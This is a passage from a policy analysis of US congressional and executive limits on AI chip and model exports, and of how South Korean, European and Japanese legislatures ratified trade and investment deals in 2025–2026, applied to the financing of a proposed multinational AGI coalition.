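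This approach may appeal to legislators who dislike paying partners, since it needs no appropriation. But it gives allied toolmakers a reason to remove American parts from their machines, as some satellite makers did after 1998, and that would weaken the next threat. The Dutch government has objected to the bill on behalf of ASML, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Congressional negotiators later softened a provision that would have banned companies like ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from servicing restricted machines in China, allowing them to ask for American permission instead.

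The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as Representative Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025, would benefit allies mostly through American companies. It has a licence exemption for trusted American companies, much like the one in the GAIN AI Act. To qualify, a company would have to undergo annual audits and have no more than 10 percent of its ownership in countries of concern.

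The Commerce Department would only have to "consider" ways to extend this exemption to allies. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes the result as exporting AI as a service to allies while Americans keep the processors. Close allies such as Japan can already buy most chips without a licence, so the exemption would matter more to partners like the United Arab Emirates, which has the money and energy for large data centres.

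The Chip Security Act would also apply to friendly buyers. The Senate version, sponsored by Tom Cotton of Arkansas, would require a way to track the location of advanced chips and require exporters to tell the government if a buyer diverted or tampered with them. In September 2026, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council told congressional leaders that the bill would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted." Nvidia and other companies had also argued that tracking might not be technically feasible. But on November 30 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its software for locating chips.

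In an AGI coalition, tracking could help a president win approval for larger chip transfers. Legislators worried about smuggling could check where the chips were, and a partner that did not plan to resell them would lose little. A partner might object more strongly if the tracking software could also reveal what the chips were doing or turn them off.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department require licences for using chips over the internet, as well as for exporting them. A foreign company can currently avoid a ban on buying chips by renting them in another country. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* predicts that a remote-access law would stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Singapore. Data centres there would keep their chips but lose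 customers. A broadly written law could also affect partners in a joint AGI project, whose researchers might do much of their work on computers in the United States.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

If Trump vetoed a separate bill restricting exports, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Supporters therefore tried to put the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts into the annual defence bill. Beijing protested against their move in July 2026, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the protest as part of an escalating technology rivalry. By September, Republicans had agreed to include the measures in a large amendment to the Senate's bill, but the bill was stuck until after the elections.

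Support grew in November because of a scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing restricted chips to China. On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to approve adding the three measures to the final defence bill. When Eastland reported this the next day, the negotiators had not released the final text, and both houses still had to vote on it.

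Reports from that week differ on how long the bill would keep the most advanced chips from China. Lau and colleagues wrote on December 1 that the updated AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales permanently, while Eastland wrote that it was meant to block them for at least 18 months. Earlier versions had different limits. Mast's original bill would have stopped all licences until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy on chip exports. After Mast's committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 2 in January, its senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said that sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would stop for at least two years, according to Roll Call.

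Both December reports could be right, though only the final text can settle this. Under the original bill, officials could change the technical definition of a restricted chip starting 18 months after the strategy reached Congress. If the final bill has a similar rule, the ban might have no end date, but officials might be able to exempt older chips after 18 months.

The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the three measures have good prospects. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance of at least a couple of them passing as high as 65 percent in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign the bill because he wanted more defence spending. This is likely but not certain, because Trump vetoed the defence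 bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode him.

Congressional leaders were also considering combining the defence bill with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Temporary funding was due to run out on December 11, as Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* noted. Vetoing the combined bill could have shut down much of the government, so the chip restrictions would have been even harder for Trump to reject.

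### The order of June 12, 2026

The Trump administration imposed the most abrupt restriction on allies' access to AI, and Congress did not vote on it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Amazon's chief executive then reportedly warned the Treasury secretary of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he thought the flaw was too narrow to justify withdrawing them, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

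The administration's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred every foreign national from using either model (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). It made no exception for allies, foreigners living in the United States or Anthropic's foreign employees. By several accounts, no earlier export control had targeted specific AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which of its users were foreign, so it turned off both models for everyone that night.

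American institutions got access back first. On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, 18 days after the order. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Anthropic that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate". At the White House's request, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted American organisations.

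With an interruption of 18 days a year, a partner would lose only about 5 percent of its access. The earlier example of hosted access assumed something worse, a 10 percent chance each year of losing access permanently. Still, the June order gives partners reason to take that risk seriously. Allied users lost the models within hours because of a security flaw they hadn't caused, even though Washington had no dispute with their governments over it. A partner using such a model to run its hospitals or defend its networks would have had no time to prepare.

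Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology firm, sued the federal government over what it called "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm from the order to its developers in Canada. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick to explain the order's legal basis and say when users would get the models back. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest models, without any law or process.

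In August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, wrote to the administration that sudden interruptions could lead governments and companies abroad to adopt Chinese models, according to MeriTalk. They asked for a clear process and said it would ultimately need a law. It is unclear whether allied governments would switch, especially after an interruption of less than three weeks.

These complaints may overstate how much Congress would do for partners. Because Anthropic had to shut off the models for everyone, the order also hurt American customers, who could complain to their representatives. If the company could have blocked only foreigners, its American customers would have had much less reason to object. With better tools for checking users' nationality, an administration could cut off partners with less political opposition at home.

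### What restrictions on China reveal about allies

Congress has shown more interest in restricting chips than in sharing them, but most of the votes were about China. The 42-to-2 committee vote for the AI OVERWATCH Act does not show how many members would object to sending the same chips to Japan. Under the original bill, officials would have to certify that a sale would leave enough chips and components for American buyers before approving a licence for a country of concern, but not for an ally.

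Some of the reasons for restricting China also apply to allies. Megaspeed was based in Singapore, a member of Pax Silica. On November 23, the Commerce Department placed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on a list of foreign firms whose purchases of American technology it restricts. Legislators worried about this kind of diversion might approve chips for a partner only if American companies ran the data centres or could track every chip. A partner's enforcement record could therefore affect the ratification limit as much as its value to the project.

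The dispute over China also suggests that money may not overcome a security objection in Congress. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which are less advanced than Blackwells, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The House committee still voted overwhelmingly for tighter controls the following month. A similar charge on exports to an ally might be more persuasive because fewer members would see the sale as dangerous, but it would also reduce the ally's gain from the transfer.

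Stricter rules for China could free some chips for allies, though probably not many. Roll Call reported that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The larger benefit might be political, since a president who had been firm with China could more easily defend generous terms for Japan or Britain.

### The new Congress

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027, with Hakeem Jeffries expected to become speaker. Republican leaders therefore had a reason to settle the chip restrictions in December, while they could still influence the terms.

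Democratic leaders have objected mainly to Trump's chip sales to China and to the way he makes decisions about AI. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader in December, accused him of negotiating away American export controls. But Schumer sponsored the MATCH Act, so he is willing to pressure allies. This Congress might be most receptive to public rules that give allies dependable access to chips and models if they control their own exports. A private agreement between Trump and Nvidia to supply the same allies could meet much more resistance.

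Committee chairs can hold hearings and demand documents on chip licences even when they have no legal power to block them. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees 30 days' notice of proposed chip sales to countries of concern. Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrats on the two committees, may become their chairs. Both have pushed for stricter controls on China, and either could ask what would stop chips in a proposed transfer to an ally from reaching China.

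Democrats could also pass new laws on access to AI models, but with 56 senators they would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60, as well as Trump's signature. Trahan was already reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require audits of AI systems that help build new models, and more reporting of safety incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to stop the release of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

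Such a law could protect partners from another order like the one in June, for example by requiring officials to give notice and publish their reasons. But it could also give the government a clearer right to cut partners off. Partners would probably want exceptions for essential services and a way to challenge a decision. Members of Congress who feared a dangerous model might be reluctant to let a foreign government delay the model's shutdown.

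## Ratification on the partners' side

An AGI coalition could fail even if Congress approved every transfer a president had promised, because the partners' legislatures might refuse to approve their side of the deal. In return for the transfers, partners might offer investment, market access, export restrictions or changes to their regulations. Some of these commitments need no legislative vote. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 through ministerial rules, so they could probably adopt the controls that the MATCH Act would require in the same way. Cutting tariffs or investing public money is more likely to need legislation.

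The trade deals of 2025 and 2026 are the best recent evidence of how allied legislatures treat such promises. Trump had imposed or threatened high tariffs on imports from allies, which offered investment or lower tariffs of their own to limit the damage.

### South Korea's $350 billion

Trump and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, settled their terms at a summit on October 29, 2025. The United States would lower its tariff on Korean goods from 25 to 15 percent. In return, South Korea would invest $150 billion in American shipbuilding and $200 billion in other industries, according to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025). It would pay no more than $20 billion a year. KEI, a Washington institute that studies the country, reports that South Korea could ask to change the timing if the payments destabilised its currency.

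The package covered much more than money. South Korea agreed to end its 50,000-car limit on imports that meet American safety standards instead of Korean ones, according to USTR's *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade*. The United States backed South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines and offered it a path to enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel.

The two governments signed a memorandum on the investments on November 14, and South Korean politicians then disagreed about whether the National Assembly had to ratify it. The constitution requires the Assembly's consent to treaties that place a major financial burden on the state, and the conservative opposition, the People Power Party, argued that the memorandum did so. The ruling Democratic Party replied that Washington had changed its tariffs by executive order, so ratification would make the memorandum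 more binding only on South Korea, as KBS World's *MDE sobre aranceles Corea-EEUU no necesita ratificación parlamentaria* reported. Jung Tae-ho, one of its legislators, added that the government needed to stay flexible over ten years of investments. The party wanted a law that allowed the government to invest without obliging it to.

American negotiators had given the Assembly little reason to hurry. Under the deal, the tariff on cars would fall, effective November 1, once the bill was submitted to parliament, even if it never passed, according to Global Trade Magazine's *U.S. and South Korea Detail New Trade and Investment Terms* (2025). The ruling party submitted the bill on November 26, and it sat in committee for two months. Each party blamed the other in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DP and PPP blame each other for Trump's threat* (2026), but some ruling-party leaders conceded they had felt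 no urgency because the lower tariffs were already in effect. An opposition member chaired the committee, but the ruling party held 162 of the Assembly's 296 seats and could probably have moved faster.

In late January 2026, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean cars, medicines and other goods back to 25 percent because the Assembly had not acted. On February 9, the Assembly set up a special committee of both main parties. Members had submitted nine rival bills by that Thursday, according to *Bills in limbo* (Lee, 2026).

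Kim Joon-hyung, who belongs to a small party close to the government, pointed out that the US Supreme Court might soon strike down many of Trump's tariffs. South Korea would then be the only side bound by a law, so he suggested that the Assembly merely pretend to act, as Kyunghyang Shinmun's *트럼프 ‘관세 인상’ 경고에…여 “국회 비준, 한국에 불리” 야 “무법적 행태* reported. The Court did strike them down on February 20, but its ruling did not cover the tariffs on cars, which rested on a different law. The administration soon began a trade investigation that could lead to new tariffs in place of those struck down. Hours after the investigation began, on March 12, the Assembly passed the bill by 226 votes to 8. At least 64 of the votes in favour came from outside the ruling party.

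### What the Assembly added

The law set up a state corporation with about $1.35 billion in capital to manage the investments. Most of the money for the projects will come from returns on the country's foreign exchange reserves, according to The Korea Herald's *National Assembly passes Korea-US strategic investment bill*. The government can also borrow if it needs more.

The main safeguard is a test of "commercial feasibility", which requires each investment to generate enough cash to cover its principal and interest over its lifespan (The Business Times, *South Korean parliament approves US$350 billion US investment Bill*). The government can make exceptions for national security or supply chains, but only if the relevant parliamentary committees agree. For other projects, it only has to report to the Assembly beforehand, which replaced an earlier requirement for prior approval. Son Sol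 of the small Progressive Party thought this gave legislators too little power. "We cannot be the money machine Trump wants us to be," she said, according to WTOP News' *South Korean lawmakers pass law to manage Seoul’s pledge of $350 billion* (2026).

The Assembly thus accepted a very large sum but allowed South Korea only to lend or invest the money, not give it away. This limit also gave the country's negotiators grounds to object to projects they disliked. In September, President Lee said the country would pursue "only projects with commercial viability", and that some American terms were hard to accept. It is impossible to tell how much of this resistance came from the law, since he had other good reasons to protect the money.

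The two sides had not settled on the first project at that point. The leading candidate was a $22.3 billion gas power plant in Texas. American officials reportedly wanted about $10 billion by the end of the year, while Seoul had considered sending $2.2 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea-US $200 bil. investment talks hit last-stage hurdles over 'commercial viability'*. They were also arguing over eight nuclear reactors in the United States, two of which South Korea wanted to use its own design. South Korea had also reportedly asked for about 20 percent of the American reactor company Westinghouse, with voting rights and board seats, while the Americans preferred to offer 5 to 10 percent without votes.

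These delays affected what South Korea was supposed to receive. The submarine and nuclear fuel commitments do not legally depend on the investments, but *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reported in November that the president's National Security Office had acknowledged the slow investments had held up talks on security cooperation. Those talks had effectively stalled after a first meeting in June.

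The new Congress could make the projects harder to agree on. *Seoul's $350B US investment pledge faces a second set of rules* (Lee, 2026) describes a Democratic bill that would give priority to American jobs and suppliers and require new disclosures. Trump could veto it, but if it became law, a project would have to satisfy American legislators who wanted the work for their districts and still earn enough to meet the Korean test. Korean companies would probably also get fewer orders, which would weaken support in Seoul for the investments.

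### The European Parliament and Greenland

The European Union reached a trade deal with Trump at Turnberry in Scotland on July 27, 2025. The United States would cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent, and the EU would abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. Verfassungsblog's *Avoiding the Turnberry Trap* (2026) describes the deal as a legally non-binding political agreement. The EU still had to pass legislation to change its tariffs, which gave the European Parliament a vote.

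Many members of the European Parliament thought the US trade deal was lopsided, but according to Aaj News' *EU lawmakers stall US trade deal in protest over Greenland*, they had seemed willing to accept it with conditions, such as an expiry date after 18 months. In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on several European countries to make them let him acquire Greenland, a Danish territory. Parliament's trade committee postponed its vote on January 21. Trump withdrew the threat, and the next day Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, said this was enough to justify going ahead.

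The committee stopped work again on February 23, three days after the Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs. In the European Parliament's *EU–US trade legislation*, the committee's chairman, Bernd Lange, said the Americans had lost a key instrument for carrying out the deal and that "business as usual is not an option". The ruling gave Europeans some reason to reconsider a concession they had made under threat of those tariffs.

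Parliament backed the main text on March 26 by 417 votes to 154, but with conditions. The EU's tariff cuts would depend on the United States lowering its tariffs on steel products and would expire in March 2028. The EU could also suspend the deal if Washington threatened a member state's territory. Lange said the Greenland dispute had led to that clause and called the changes "weatherproofing", according to the Los Angeles Times' *EU lawmakers approve trade deal with U.S., but add safeguards* (2026).

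At the start of May, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 25 percent on European cars unless the EU carried out the deal by July 4, The Parliament Magazine's *A year on, the EU has a trade deal with the U.S* reported. Later that month, Parliament's negotiators compromised with the member governments. The tariff cuts would now last until the end of 2029 and start without waiting for the United States to act on steel, but the European Commission could suspend them if the United States had not acted by the end of 2026. Some members of Parliament thought this substantially weakened their conditions, according to Newswav's *EU approves implementation of US tariffs under Trump hammer*. Parliament still approved the main text on June 16 by 440 votes to 151, slightly more support than in March, and the text took effect on July 1.

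The threat was probably only one reason for the compromise. The member governments had originally endorsed the deal unchanged, so Parliament would have had to give up some of its conditions anyway. But the deadline made further delay risky, particularly for members of Parliament from car-making regions.

The conditions may soon matter because in November the Trump administration proposed a new 15 percent tariff on EU goods after its trade investigation. American officials called the tariff consistent with Turnberry, and the Commission replied that it expected them to respect the ceiling, according to Frankl (2026), in *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*. If the US exceeds the ceiling, the EU can bring back its own tariffs.

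### Japan's pledge

In July 2025, Japan promised $550 billion, more than South Korea did, without asking its parliament, the Diet, to ratify the agreement. South Korea's ruling party cited this as a precedent. The Japanese government planned to provide the money mainly through two state-owned institutions, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation and the export insurer NEXI, which already had legal authority to finance companies' projects abroad.

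This avoided a vote on the pledge as a whole, but the Diet still votes on some of the money behind it, because it approves the bank's annual budget and the limits on government guarantees. Opponents could have used those votes to attack the pledge, though the votes also covered much else. The governing coalition had good reason to prefer this route, since it had just lost its majority in the upper house and already lacked one in the lower house.

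The terms might have been hard to defend in a separate vote. Under the memorandum the two governments signed in September 2025, Japan receives half of a project's distributed earnings until it has recovered a set amount, and only 10 percent after that.

| | South Korea | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main promise | $350 billion of investment | No tariffs on American industrial goods | $550 billion of investment, loans and guarantees |
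| Legislative approval | Special law, 226 votes to 8 | Tariff law, 440 votes to 151 | No separate vote on the pledge |
| Time from agreement to that vote | Over 4 months | Almost 11 months | None needed |
| Main conditions legislators added | Investments must repay their cost | The EU can suspend its tariff cuts, which expire in 2029 | None specific to the pledge |

A partner in an AGI coalition could likewise pay through an existing development bank or sovereign wealth fund. This would be quicker than passing a law, and the leader would face fewer new conditions. But the partner's government would have less legal protection against American demands for more money, and a later government could more easily say that parliament had never agreed to the deal.

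### When both legislatures set limits

In the earlier two-country example, the governments of the leader, A, and its partner, B, would both accept any transfer between 5 and 35. Suppose A's legislature will approve at most 8 and B's parliament will accept no less than 9. Then there is no deal, and the two countries lose the whole surplus of 30, although both governments wanted a deal.

A strict parliament does not always help its own government, even when a deal is possible. If A's limit were 12, the two sides would settle on 12 under Nash's solution whether B's parliament demanded 9 or set no minimum. The demand would help B if A could make a single final offer, because A would have to offer 9 instead of 5. Tarar similarly found, in a model with limits on both sides, that such constraints can help or hurt depending on what each side knows.

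Pressure from A can raise or lower the minimum transfer B needs. As in the earlier MATCH Act example, a threat that leaves B with 6 instead of 10 if it stays out lowers that minimum from 5 to 1. But the threat may also convince B's parliament that A cannot be trusted. If there is an even chance that A will break the agreement after B has paid its share, leaving B with 2, B needs a transfer of 5, the same as before the threat, because an even chance of 10 or 2 is worth the 6 it would get by staying out.

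A suspension clause can reduce this damage. If B could stop its payments when A broke the agreement, it might be left with 4 instead of 2, and its minimum would fall from 5 to 3. Safeguards can therefore enlarge the set of transfers B's parliament will accept, even when they look like obstacles to a deal.

In 2026, tariff threats helped ratification in some cases and stalled it in another. The threats to South Korea in January and to the EU in May were clearly conditional on the legislature passing a particular law, and both legislatures did so within two months. The Greenland threat was unrelated to legislation. It gave European legislators reason to think that approving the trade deal would not protect them from new tariffs, and they stopped work on the deal. Putnam had noticed that foreign pressure can produce a domestic backlash, though he thought it more often helped.

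### Tariff deals and a voluntary coalition

South Korea's pledge suggests that partners could afford to join an AGI coalition. If Forethought's project raised $1 trillion, the eight partner governments would supply about $167 billion, less than half what South Korea alone promised. They would contribute about $21 billion each on average, roughly the most South Korea agreed to pay in one year.

But South Korea was paying to recover part of what it had lost, since most Korean goods entered the United States without tariffs under a free trade agreement before 2025. An AGI coalition would offer something new, which parliaments might be more willing to pay for. However, a tariff hurts carmakers and their workers immediately, while the benefits of AGI are uncertain and might arrive years later. Without a threat like the ones in 2026, legislatures would probably take longer to approve a contribution.

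The difference would be smaller if joining were not really voluntary. A partner might fear that countries outside the coalition would lose all influence over AGI, or Washington might threaten tariffs on countries that refused to join. In either case, the trade deals would be a closer comparison.

The conditions that legislators added probably apply better to an AGI coalition than the sums or the speed of approval. A Korean-style repayment test would be difficult for an AGI project to pass, since it might spend hundreds of billions of dollars before earning anything. South Korea's law lists AI as a priority sector and allows exceptions for national security, but the government would need the consent of parliamentary committees to use those exceptions. European legislators would probably want an expiry date and a right to suspend payments, especially after the June 2026 order that cut foreigners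 off from Anthropic's models. Those terms would protect the partners but make the project's funding less secure.

Partners that provide a lot of money may want more control than the American side will approve. South Korea asked for votes and board seats in Westinghouse, and its legislators could ask for the same in an AGI company. Under Forethought's design, the average partner would have less than 2 percent of the votes, which could be hard to defend in South Korea.
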